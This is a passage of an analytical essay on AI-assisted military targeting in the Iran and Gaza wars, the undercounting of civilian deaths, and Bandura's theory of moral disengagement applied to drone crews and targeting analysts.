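In the 30 days before the war, the United States moved hundreds of fighters, dozens of refueling tankers and two aircraft carriers with their escorts into position. Central Command called this the "largest regional concentration of American military firepower in a generation", according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Cyber and space units disrupted Iran's communications and sensors as the attack began. A force of that size with a list of known military sites could have hit many of them on the first day without Maven. Cooper said the opening was nearly double the scale of the American assault on Iraq in 2003. If he meant the number of targets, the 2003 assault hit more than half as many, years before Maven existed.

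The later figures also suggest that software was not the main limit. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) lists more than 11,000 targets in total, so the average after the first day was roughly 360 a day. If software had set the pace, there would be no obvious reason for the daily number to fall so sharply. The fact sheet also lists more than 11,000 combat flights, about one for each target. Ships and ground launchers hit some targets and one bomber can hit several, but the similar totals suggest that the supply of aircraft and crews mattered a great deal.

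Software may have mattered more once the planned targets ran low. On 11 March, when American forces had struck about 5,500 targets, Donald Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". By 28 March they had struck about as many again. Some of these may have been launchers that Iran had moved, sites that needed a second strike, or targets that planners had considered too unimportant for the first week. Nobody outside the military can tell how many came from software. In July, according to Axios, Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, and the war continued.

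Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The Iran war supports his point about victory, since the campaign hit thousands of targets without ending the conflict. Renic and Schwarz go further, writing that for systems such as the Gospel, "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome". That matches the Israeli officers' accounts of how they used the Gospel and Lavender, but the same programs could help staff drop doubtful targets if their commanders asked for that.

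### Do the tools reduce harm?

Officials have offered little evidence that AI targeting tools spare civilians. Cooper attributed the campaign's progress to "lethality, precision and rapid innovation", and Hawkins said the tools helped leaders make smarter decisions. In the remarks that DefenseScoop and Manson reported, neither gave a figure for civilian deaths avoided. Larry Lewis, who had faulted the Pentagon for not checking its casualty estimates against real strikes, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. He also said that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such mistakes.

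Hegseth's claim of precision is also hard to reconcile with his promise, in the same briefing, of "no stupid rules of engagement". Even if crews hit the chosen point every time, loose rules can let commanders choose more targets and accept more deaths around them.

Precision tends to merge two questions that British doctrine keeps separate. According to a War on the Rocks article, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. Using a smaller bomb may make it lawful to strike a workshop, but the strike may still be unwise if, for example, the workshop's owner is helping to arrange a ceasefire. The article suggests using AI to challenge proposed strikes on such grounds. That would be a better use of the time that software saves than finding another target.

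### How far machine recommendations change the comparison

Elke Schwarz told Arab News that AI can obscure people's sense of responsibility for mistakes and so make them more willing to use force. The experiments with cadets support the claim about responsibility, though the effect was small. Their support for the claim about force is mixed.

Machine recommendations probably strengthen advantageous comparison. Officials could already compare guided bombs with unguided ones, and now they can compare a campaign planned with software to a slower one planned without it. The evidence for this is officials' public statements, and nobody has tested whether the comparison leads officers to approve strikes they would otherwise refuse. The moral justification for the war itself seems unchanged. Hegseth defended the attack on Iran by citing Iran's missiles, its nuclear program and the Americans it had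 killed, and neither he nor Caine mentioned AI in their prepared remarks.

No one has proven that the promise of precision leads to more strikes. Software is more likely to increase strikes by making targets easier to find, and it could do that even if staff never thought of their bombing as humane.

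## Who counts the dead, and who is blamed for them?

To know whether a bombing campaign spared civilians, someone has to count the people it killed, and the official count usually comes from the force that dropped the bombs. If its staff miss most of the dead, they can sincerely believe that they are sparing civilians. Such ignorance can be a distortion of consequences. When the deaths are beyond dispute, officials can still blame the enemy for them, a mechanism called attribution of blame.

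### What a camera can see after a strike

Suppose the smaller bomb has hit the furniture workshop. The next morning, analysts compare pictures from before and after the strike. They mainly want to tell the commander whether he needs to strike again, and they can judge that from a collapsed roof. The pictures won't show whether a fragment killed a child behind a curtain in the flats. To find that out, someone would have to ask the neighbors or the hospital.

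The journalist Azmat Khan obtained 1,311 of the American military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, out of at least 2,866 from 2014 to early 2018. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) found that the military had judged 216 of these reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They regularly dismissed reports because video showed no bodies in the rubble, though the footage was often too short to establish whether there were any. Aerial video also often misses people who are indoors, under trees or beneath the tarpaulins that shade market stalls.

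Some American casualty reports were badly wrong. In July 2016 American forces bombed what they took for three ISIS staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where families were sheltering, and more than 120 villagers died. That April the military had reported killing an Australian ISIS recruiter in Mosul. The strike had killed four civilians, and police arrested the recruiter months later on the Turkish border. In another case, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reviewers dropped a report of 30 deaths in Siha, a district of Mosul, because they couldn't find the district, though Google Maps listed it as "Sihah".

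Khan and Gopal (2017) tried to measure the undercount in an earlier investigation, *The Uncounted*. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq soon after ISIS had left, and checked 103 strikes in three areas against the records of the American-led coalition. One strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition counted civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017), so the rate on the ground was 31 times higher. Some of that gap may come from the choice of areas, since the official figure covers all of Iraq, including strikes with no civilians nearby. But the gap seems too large for that to explain all of it.

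One of the strikes destroyed the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo, an account manager, and his brother. It killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted video of the strike online that day, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. It counted the four dead as ISIS until the reporters asked about them.

Failing to see a family under a tarpaulin is an error that requires no moral disengagement. Distortion in Bandura's sense requires that people avoid finding out what happened. While ISIS held a town, the military could say that its officials could hardly interview witnesses there. That reason no longer applied once ISIS left, and the reporters then did the interviews. In many cases the command that had approved a strike also investigated it, and so had a reason to find nothing. Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for Central Command, told Khan that the military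 investigated each credible case and that an honest mistake was not in itself grounds for discipline. He was right about discipline, but the military can't learn from a mistaken strike if it records the strike as a success.

### Enemies until proven otherwise

Often nobody knows who a dead man was, so the total depends on how staff classify him. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Officials defended this as common sense, arguing that people near a senior al-Qaeda figure were probably up to no good. In 2016 the government denied that it treated every man near a target as a combatant. Bandura wrote that the military often classed slain bystanders as "enemies killed in action" until proven otherwise, and that this made killing them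 easier.

Suppose a strike on a workshop kills a watchman, a truck driver, a baker walking home and the baker's wife. Under a rule that counts the men killed as enemies unless an investigation clears them, the record shows three enemies and one civilian. The staff have little reason to investigate because the strike appears to have gone well. The next commander who asks how many civilians such strikes kill will get a low number from people who believe it.

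Categories can remove people from a count in other ways. The Pentagon's count of civilians killed in 2025 included nobody killed in its air strikes on boats, according to CBS News.

Intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham that in earlier wars they would listen to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died. In this war in Gaza, they said, the army skipped that step for junior militants whom Lavender had marked, to save time. If that is right, the army couldn't know how often it had killed the man it was aiming at, let alone how many of his neighbors.

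### 8,900 names and 53,000 dead

Israel's military intelligence kept one careful list, a classified database of 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported in August 2025 that by May the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted 53,000 deaths. Subtracting the 8,900 listed fighters leaves 83 percent of the deaths, which the three publications took to be civilians. Israeli officials had claimed that one or two civilians had died for each fighter.

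The main objection is that the army can't name every fighter it kills. *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (Mohr, 2025) sets out criticisms by Salo Aizenberg, a board member of the pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting. The database leaves out unidentified fighters, members of smaller armed groups, wartime recruits and Hamas's political wing, and Aizenberg says the ministry's total includes natural deaths and people Hamas killed. The Forward's *There's a shocking new report on civilian deaths in Gaza* also points out that the army never claimed the named fighters were the only ones it had killed.

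Most of these criticisms are fair, and +972's own sources conceded that the true number of dead fighters was probably higher. The criticism about politicians is weaker, because a mayor who takes no part in the fighting is legally a civilian even if he belongs to Hamas. The ministry's total may also be too low, since many bodies lie under rubble.

If two civilians died for each fighter, about 17,700 of the 53,000 dead were fighters, and the army killed about as many fighters it could not name as fighters it could. That is possible. If the ratio was one to one, as Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2024, the army killed about 17,600 fighters it could not name, twice as many as it could. That is hard to believe of an army with such extensive surveillance.

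The military's first statement to +972 did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian had asked about the same data, it called them incorrect without giving the correct ones. In January 2026 Israeli media quoted senior officers accepting that the war had killed about 70,000 people, a total the military had long questioned. *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza* (Ayyub, 2026) adds that the military said the published details did not reflect its official data. *Gaza death toll*, from All Israel News, a source sympathetic to Israel, gives the Israeli estimate of dead fighters as about 25,000. Combined with the ministry's total of 71,667, that estimate implies that about 65 percent of the dead were civilians, or nearly two for each fighter. This is the lowest of these estimates of the civilian share.

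The dispute is over how to classify the unidentified dead. The 83 percent figure counts all of them as civilians, while field commanders tended to count them as militants. An official source told +972 that at the start of the war the army had relied on commanders who said "I killed five terrorists." An intelligence source who accompanied troops said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." Yossi Sariel, who then led Unit 8200, sent his staff a daily graph of militants killed, known as the "war dashboard". Itzhak Brik, a retired general who has long criticized the army, said that officers lied about the numbers because the army measured success by them, much as American officers in Vietnam had inflated the body count.

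### An American attempt to keep count

The Pentagon tried to improve its own counting after a series of disastrous strikes, including one that killed ten members of a family in Kabul in August 2021. In August 2022 it published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Military Times' *A center of excellence for preventing civilian harm is coming* (2022) described policies for compensating victims and a new center that would keep strike data in one place so that the military could learn from it. More than 150 specialists eventually worked at the Pentagon and in commands around the world, checking, for instance, whether the people going in and out of a building suggested that it was a headquarters or a school.

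The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. A data platform with standard reports of civilian harm was due to start operating on 1 October 2025. In February 2025, however, two senior officials separately proposed abolishing the center or shrinking it drastically. Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army stopped paying for the platform, the steering committee stopped meeting and many of the specialists left. The Pentagon did not fully meet any of the objectives on time. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have.

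Some of the program's troubles began before Hegseth. The inspector general also blamed slow hiring and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which tasks. The Pentagon's policy chief partly agreed with the report but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. At a congressional hearing that week, the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, attributed some of the disruption to reorganization, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the committee, told him he was breaking the law. Just Security has relayed doubts about the inspector general's political independence because of his earlier ties to the Trump administration. Those ties make his criticism of the administration more credible.

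The cuts affected what commanders could know. In the week of the report, the American commander of the war with Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means of corroborating reported strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). His command had lost all its civilian-protection staff, ProPublica's Megan Rose told NPR. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that scores of incidents in that war deserve at least a first review, though many involve Israeli strikes. The Pentagon has about two dozen civilian-protection specialists left and may go back to about 70 if Hegseth approves.

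A commander who truthfully says he can't confirm any deaths may not be deceiving anyone. Officials had already avoided finding out by dismissing the people who could have confirmed the deaths.

### When the enemy really does hide behind civilians

Armies often explain civilian deaths by saying that the enemy used human shields, and this is sometimes true. International law forbids using civilians to protect military objectives, and ISIS and Hamas have both done it. All six officers who described Lavender accepted that Hamas placed fighters and tunnels among civilians.

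But the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) states that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians. If a rocket crew forces a family to stay in a house, the crew commits a crime, but the officer planning to bomb the house must still weigh the family's lives. The Pentagon took a different view in its 2015 manual on the law of war, which said that harm to human shields would not make an attack disproportionate. It argued that the enemy would otherwise benefit from using them. That is a real problem, but this rule made it easier to justify killing the victims of a crime, and the Pentagon dropped it in a revision the following year.

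The claim that an enemy uses human shields becomes an excuse when it replaces the facts of a particular strike. A militant who goes home to sleep near his children is not using them as shields merely by being there, yet the Israeli army's tracking software alerted officers when militants came home. Razzo's family had no ISIS fighters to shield. In a speech replayed by Democracy Now!, Barack Obama contrasted ISIS, "which uses civilians as human shields", with America's "most precise air campaign in history". He was right about ISIS, but the contrast did not show how often American bombs had hit the wrong house. As with other justifications of force, the test is whether a commander who cites human shields also watches the target for longer before striking.

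The missiles in the Minab strike were aimed at the school building itself, so officials could hardly say that Iran had used the pupils as shields. They might still have complained that Iran had put a school beside a naval base, since armies should keep military sites away from civilians where they can. Donald Trump at first blamed Iran, and also suggested that "somebody else" might be responsible. Asked about a preliminary finding that American forces had done it, he said he didn't know about it, according to an article reposted by Newswav.

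If Trump believed that Iran had fired the missile, he was mistaken and had no guilt to avoid. If he had not asked who fired it, his statement is a good example of both mechanisms, since he blamed the enemy for deaths whose cause he had avoided learning. His words alone don't show which it was.

### Does software learn who died?

Engineers can correct a program's mistakes only if somebody records them as mistakes. Suppose a program marks 1,000 men as militants and is wrong about 100 of them. If the army kills them all, skips the assessments and records 1,000 dead militants, its records will show no mistakes, and the score that led to each man's death will also be the evidence that killing him was justified. If engineers train the next version on those records, it will learn from 100 false examples and mark more men like them as militants.

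No public evidence shows whether this has happened. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has said whether strike results are fed back into Lavender or Maven, or in what form. The only outcome the sources described on Unit 8200's dashboard was a tally of dead militants. The Israeli database was better, because each death it listed as certain had a specific piece of intelligence attached, but it recorded nothing about who else was in the house.

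Armies also failed to learn from their mistakes when people did the counting. Khan's newspaper searched the American assessments for patterns of error, which military officials admitted they had never done. Larry Lewis tried to find such patterns in 2018 and told Khan that almost all of his findings had been cut from the final report.

Software would be good at checking reports of deaths. It could match a misspelled district to a map, detect calls from the phone of a man recorded as dead, or count how often men reported to be riding motorcycles "in formation" had turned out to be ordinary riders. But it would need honest records, and most of the American reviews began only because someone outside the military had complained.

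Machine recommendations probably strengthen distortion of consequences, because a steady supply of new targets leaves staff less time and less reason to find out whom the last strike killed. The evidence for this is the testimony of a few officers in one war, and American forces badly undercounted the dead in Iraq and Syria without such a supply. Machine recommendations do not seem to have changed attribution of blame. Officials blamed ISIS, Hamas and Iran for civilian deaths without referring to software, and no study has tested whether a program's recommendation makes officials more willing to blame the enemy.

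## If drone crews suffer moral injury, were they morally disengaged?

Officers who approve a strike may never learn whom it killed, but a drone crew usually finds out at once, because the camera keeps filming after the missile lands. One American pilot quoted by Bandura was sure he had good reason to kill, yet he kept going over the strikes in his head. His case doesn't fit easily with Bandura's theory, in which having a good reason helps people kill without reproaching themselves. Either he was never fully disengaged, or his disengagement didn't last.

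### What moral injury is

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay coined the term "moral injury" while treating American veterans of the Vietnam war, because he did not think that post-traumatic stress disorder explained what was ruining their lives. He meant betrayal by someone in legitimate authority, such as an officer who lies to his men about whom they are attacking. In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues extended the term to people who had done, failed to prevent, witnessed or learned of something that violated their deepest moral beliefs. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* describes this as a shift of emphasis from social relationships to the individual's mind. The newer meaning matters more for Bandura's theory, because it covers guilt over one's own acts.

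PTSD usually begins with danger. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) reports that clinical researchers associate PTSD with fear, flashbacks and startling easily, and moral injury with sorrow, regret, shame and alienation. Guilt and loss of trust occur in both. A truck driver who survived a roadside bomb may jump at every loud noise without believing he did anything wrong. A drone operator in Nevada who was never in danger may be unable to hold his son after watching a missile kill a boy of the same age.

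*Moral Injury and Post‐Traumatic Stress Disorder in War* explains that moral injury is not a psychiatric disorder, although the American manual of mental disorders has a code for moral, religious or spiritual problems. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* points out that moral injury can follow conduct that the rules of engagement allow. A pilot's guilt or calm is therefore not evidence of whether his strike was lawful.

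Troubling events are much more common than lasting injuries. Over half of about 5,000 Canadian military personnel reported such events on deployment, according to *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations*. Among the Swedish veterans in *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, 504 reported a morally challenging situation, but only eight of them scored high enough to count as morally injured.

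### How many drone crews are distressed?

Researchers have mostly counted PTSD among drone crews, and none of the figures in the table below measures moral injury. Two come from U.S. Air Force surveys summarized in the 2014 and 2019 editions of the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers*. *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* also used interviews by clinicians. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft, as reported in *Psychiatric News* (2013). Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, compared Army drone operators with other enlisted soldiers.

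| Source | People | Method | PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Deployment Psychology, 2014 | 1,084 Air Force drone operators | questionnaire | 4.3 percent had matching symptoms |
| Center for Deployment Psychology, 2019 | Air Force drone crews | questionnaire | 6.15 percent had matching symptoms |
| *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* | 85 Air Force pilots and sensor operators | questionnaires and clinical interviews | no current case due to remote warfare |
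| Psychiatric News | 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft, 2003–2011 | diagnoses | no significant difference |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 Army drone operators and 675,692 other enlisted soldiers, 2012–2014 | diagnoses | 3.26 percent of operators, 6.87 percent of others |

These rates are low. The 2014 bulletin compares the 4.3 percent with 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from deployment. The rates also depend on the method. Only 1 percent of Air Force drone operators have a PTSD diagnosis in their medical records, perhaps because pilots have a reason to avoid doctors. The Air Force grounds them after a psychiatric diagnosis until they get a waiver. Interviews are probably more reliable than the other methods because a clinician can ask what caused a symptom, but the 85 people interviewed are too few to rule out a rate of 3 percent.

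The Army operators' risk of a diagnosis was still 34 percent lower than other soldiers' after the researchers adjusted for age, recent combat and other differences. But only some Army drones carry missiles, and the study followed people for about two and a half years on average, while they were still serving. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by Chinese military doctors, cites this study for an Army rate of 8.2 percent. Nelson and colleagues reported less than half that rate, so the review's other figures should be treated with caution.

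Pilots' records may also not reflect distress among other crew members. Between 2003 and 2019, Air Force drone pilots had a lower risk of PTSD than airmen in other jobs, but the risk was 32 percent higher among the sensor operators and intelligence coordinators who work with them.

*Dwie hipotezy na temat psychiki pilotów dronów na wojnie*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, calls the traumatized drone pilot a press cliché. It traces the cliché to a 2008 Associated Press headline about operators' combat stress, though none of the operators interviewed for that story expressed particular concern about their missions. The skeptics have a good case about PTSD but a weaker one about exhaustion. A recent review of 14 studies from five countries found severe emotional exhaustion in 25 to 37 percent of drone personnel, according to Báo Mới's *Vết thương vô hình sau những trận chiến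 UAV*, a Vietnamese article that draws on the Telegraph's report. In two of the studies, between 4.4 and 8 percent had had suicidal thoughts.

The Air Force has attributed its drone crews' stress to workload, while Bandura thought a likelier cause was seeing close up the people they were killing. The evidence on general distress favors the Air Force. Xue and colleagues report that shift work, weeks of more than 50 hours and long postings are more strongly associated with distress than exposure to combat is. Bandura's explanation has more support for PTSD symptoms. In the 2019 survey, long hours predicted these symptoms, but so did the number of events in which bystanders had died and a sense of sharing responsibility for a bystander's death. The link with responsibility is what Bandura would expect if disowning responsibility protects people. However, guilt is itself a symptom of PTSD, so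 some crew members may have felt responsible because they were ill.

Better evidence may be coming. The American defense budget law for 2026 orders the Pentagon to study moral injury, PTSD, depression and burnout among drone pilots and to compare them with crews of conventional aircraft. The deadline is December 2026, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). The article also quotes the psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm, whose 2023 review found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in crews of manned aircraft, contrary to Otto and Webber's comparison of pilots. He thinks crews grow close to people they watch for weeks or months. Wagner's *Mental Health Challenges Among RPA Operators* (2025) proposes a follow-up study of the Israeli air force's operators. Ukraine now uses far more drones than the American crews ever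 flew, but Adevărul's *Sindromul „cerului sfâșiat”. Cum remodelează dronele psihicul militarilor* reports that no representative study exists of its crews who fly small attack drones.

### Bandura and Lee

In an article on drone warfare in The Psychologist in early 2017, Bandura argued that pilots switch their moral control off for work and on again for home. He thought that this daily switching was itself a strain and made it hard for pilots to keep a sense of moral integrity. Watkins-Nance, in *Posttraumatic stress syndrome in remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) pilots*, calls the same daily change "combat compartmentalization". But people can change roles without suspending their morality, as a surgeon can operate in the morning and bandage his daughter's knee in the evening while keeping the same standards.

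Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who teaches at the University of Portsmouth, disagreed in the same magazine that May. He had spent eight months researching British crews flying the Reaper drone against ISIS, watching missile strikes as they happened and interviewing 72 members of that community. In *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) wrote that the crews were under orders to cause no civilian casualties and had regularly refused shots that might have killed civilians. Sometimes this meant watching friendly soldiers remain under sniper fire without being able to help them. Lee attributed the harm crews suffered in such cases to "ongoing and active moral engagement".

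One of Lee's pilots described watching a man for weeks. The crew learned when he ate and saw him play with his children. After the strike they stayed overhead while people brought the body to his family, and watched someone fall to the floor sobbing.

Bandura replied that July in *Moral disengagement revisited* (Bandura, 2017), saying that Lee had mistaken an analysis of how crews kill for an attack on the legitimacy of drone warfare. He repeated that soldiers who are morally engaged in their mission still need disengagement to kill without being emotionally devastated. He thought the British rules put crews in a predicament where either choice could cause guilt, because holding fire meant abandoning comrades and firing might kill civilians.

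Bandura's reply explains how a pilot can believe in the war and still avoid thinking about the dead. It doesn't explain Lee's pilot, who was thinking about the dead man's family while doing his job. Bandura also describes the British rules as forbidding the kind of shots that crews refused, so the crews may have refused out of conscience or only because they were following orders.

A story that Lee told later is better evidence of conscience. According to *Operador de drone militar sofre tanto quanto quem mata de perto*, a retelling in the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta, a British crew over Afghanistan had held fire on a militant four times because civilians surrounded him. On the fifth attempt, the woman beside the pilot noticed a small child on the back of the man's bicycle and stopped the pilot from firing, although a supervisor had ordered the shot. When the man arrived, he lifted the child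 into his arms. The policy of avoiding civilian deaths supported her decision, but she still had to go against her supervisor's order. Nobody has published how often British crews refused shots, or how often they fired despite doubts, and people are probably more willing to tell a former chaplain about the refusals.

### Three ways to read the distress

Crews may disengage from some killings and not from others. This fits Bandura's description of American pilots who were troubled by dead civilians but not by dead combatants, and the link between bystander deaths and symptoms in the 2019 survey. Crews may also disengage deliberately. Dmytro Havinskyi, a former Ukrainian drone pilot, said in the Kyiv Independent's *'You try not to look at the face'* that he avoided looking at Russian soldiers' faces before killing them, because a face could stay with him for the rest of his life. He said he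 knew they were human and nobody should take pleasure in killing them.

A pilot who thinks it right to kill a militant may have no moral objection to disengage from, which weakens this reading. Bandura's critics have made the same argument about war in general. Lee's pilot could also have been distressed without condemning himself. Alexander borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a truck driver kills a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel terrible, and would think less of him if he didn't, but his grief doesn't show that he had done wrong or had earlier been morally disengaged.

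Disengagement may also work at the time and fail later. Havinskyi once received an order to kill a Russian who was crawling for cover with a badly injured leg, and he dropped a second grenade. He told the newspaper that finishing off the wounded was not right, then that the man would have bled to death anyway, and then, "Maybe that's just me trying to justify it to myself." He said such memories were usually bearable the next day but something was "still lingering". Lee told the same newspaper that trauma can emerge in drone pilots years later. Xue and colleagues propose, as a theory, that a screen may dull an operator's feelings at first and lead to more brooding later.

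Some evidence points the opposite way. The American executioner whose first execution had really affected him felt less afterwards. So did Yehor, a former Ukrainian drone commander, but the feeling that faded was joy. His first confirmed kills felt better than a birthday, and later ones were "just work". Studies that follow people only while they serve can't detect distress that begins after they leave, and brief questions may also miss distress. Serhii, another Ukrainian, said he had never struggled psychologically with killing Russians, but that he sometimes compared the roughly 130 he believes he killed with the 300 to 400 people in the village where he was born.

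The theory may be able to explain any outcome, though. Someone can call a calm pilot disengaged, attribute a distressed pilot's suffering to the strain of switching moral standards off and on, and call a pilot who refuses to fire morally engaged. Bandura wrote that disengagement spares soldiers emotional devastation, but he also used it to help explain why nearly half of drone operators were under high stress. Both claims can be true, but only if he can say in advance which operators will suffer.

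The exchange with Lee contains a small example of the same problem. A British sensor operator called ISIS fighters "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because of atrocities such as executing gay men and enslaving Yazidi women. Lee treated the remark as a legitimate moral comparison. Bandura classed it as dehumanization. It could equally be attribution of blame, or an accurate statement about ISIS. People who know the theory well can't use a remark to test it if they disagree about which mechanism the remark illustrates.

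A study that followed the same crews for years could separate these readings. Suppose researchers obtained recordings of what 200 new crew members said during each strike. Raters who knew nothing about the crew members' health would score how each one spoke of the target and who they thought was responsible. The researchers would ask the crew members about guilt in the week of the strike and again every year, including after they left the service.

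If disengagement is partial, then from the first week onward the same person should feel little guilt over the militants he had talked about impersonally and much more over a child whose killing he hadn't excused. If it fails later, the people who made the most excuses should feel the least guilt at first, but their guilt should increase the most in later years. If excuses made no difference to guilt at any time, or to how often people refused to fire, Bandura's theory would be wrong about drone crews. Its defenders would need to accept that test before seeing the results, so that they could not later say the crews must have disengaged in some way the raters had missed.

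Partial disengagement best fits the present evidence, because the distress seems to depend on who died. But the surveys all covered symptoms after the killing, and none recorded what crew members told themselves beforehand.

### Analysts who never see the result

Drone crews' distress is a poor guide to the feelings of someone who approves names from a program such as Lavender. Like the crews, an analyst with a list takes part in the decision, but she may never see the man, the house or the bodies.

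Researchers have seldom studied analysts. Xue and colleagues cite findings on intelligence coordinators, who follow the fighting on screens. Although they had never been on the battlefield, 12.9 percent reported high exposure to combat and 39 percent reported moderate exposure. The new American study will also cover troops and civilians who analyze combat imagery or assess targets. The anthropologist Georgia Butcher, who has studied drone personnel for years, said their inclusion was "long overdue," according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025). She pointed out that they work with the same information as the pilots. But analysts who watch the video differ from those who see only a score, so the researchers would need to report the two groups separately.

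Alexander expects some operators of autonomous weapons to feel responsible for the machines' killings, because officers feel responsible for what their troops do out of sight, and soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their bomb-disposal robots and grieved for them. He is disputing Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue that autonomous weapons would reduce moral injury and that using them is therefore an ethical duty. He concedes that the existing data come only from drone crews. His argument should apply even more to an analyst using a decision-support system, because an attack happens only after she or someone else accepts its recommendation.

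She has to know what happened, however. Williams's driver sees the child he has hit. An analyst who knows her list's error rate can expect some of her approvals to be wrong, but she can't tell which, so she may feel uneasy about the procedure without feeling remorse for any particular death. If she finds out, perhaps years later, she could still suffer a moral injury, since the definition includes learning about a wrong.

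The Israeli testimony fits this, though only a handful of people gave it. Most of the officers seldom learned about particular victims and said little about them, but the one who came forward because of a single bombing knew who had been in the house. He may have been more conscientious than his colleagues, but he also knew more about what his unit had done.

It is also harder to refuse when you can't see the target. The woman who stopped the shot in Afghanistan could see a child on a bicycle. An analyst looking at a score can refuse because the evidence is weak, but not because of a child she doesn't know about. No published figures show how often analysts reject a program's recommendations on moral grounds, or what happens to those who do.

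Making analysts feel guilty by forcing them to watch people die would be cruel, and exhausted analysts might make worse decisions. An army could instead tell each analyst in writing who died in the strikes she had approved, including the civilians, and let her reopen similar files. She could then recognize her mistakes without watching hours of video. Clinicians would need to support her, and she would need to trust that she could ask for help without losing her job. DefenseScoop notes that drone personnel are already reluctant to talk to researchers because they fear losing their jobs.

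Drone crews were probably morally disengaged during some killings, mostly of people they regarded as legitimate enemies, but many were not disengaged when civilians were at risk. Moral injury does not refute Bandura's theory, but neither he nor Lee had evidence that could show when disengagement began or ended. Machine recommendations probably make it easier for staff to stay disengaged, because many never see the people whose deaths they approve. This is an inference from drone crews and a few Israeli officers. Analysts may show less distress than drone crews simply because they know less about what they have done.
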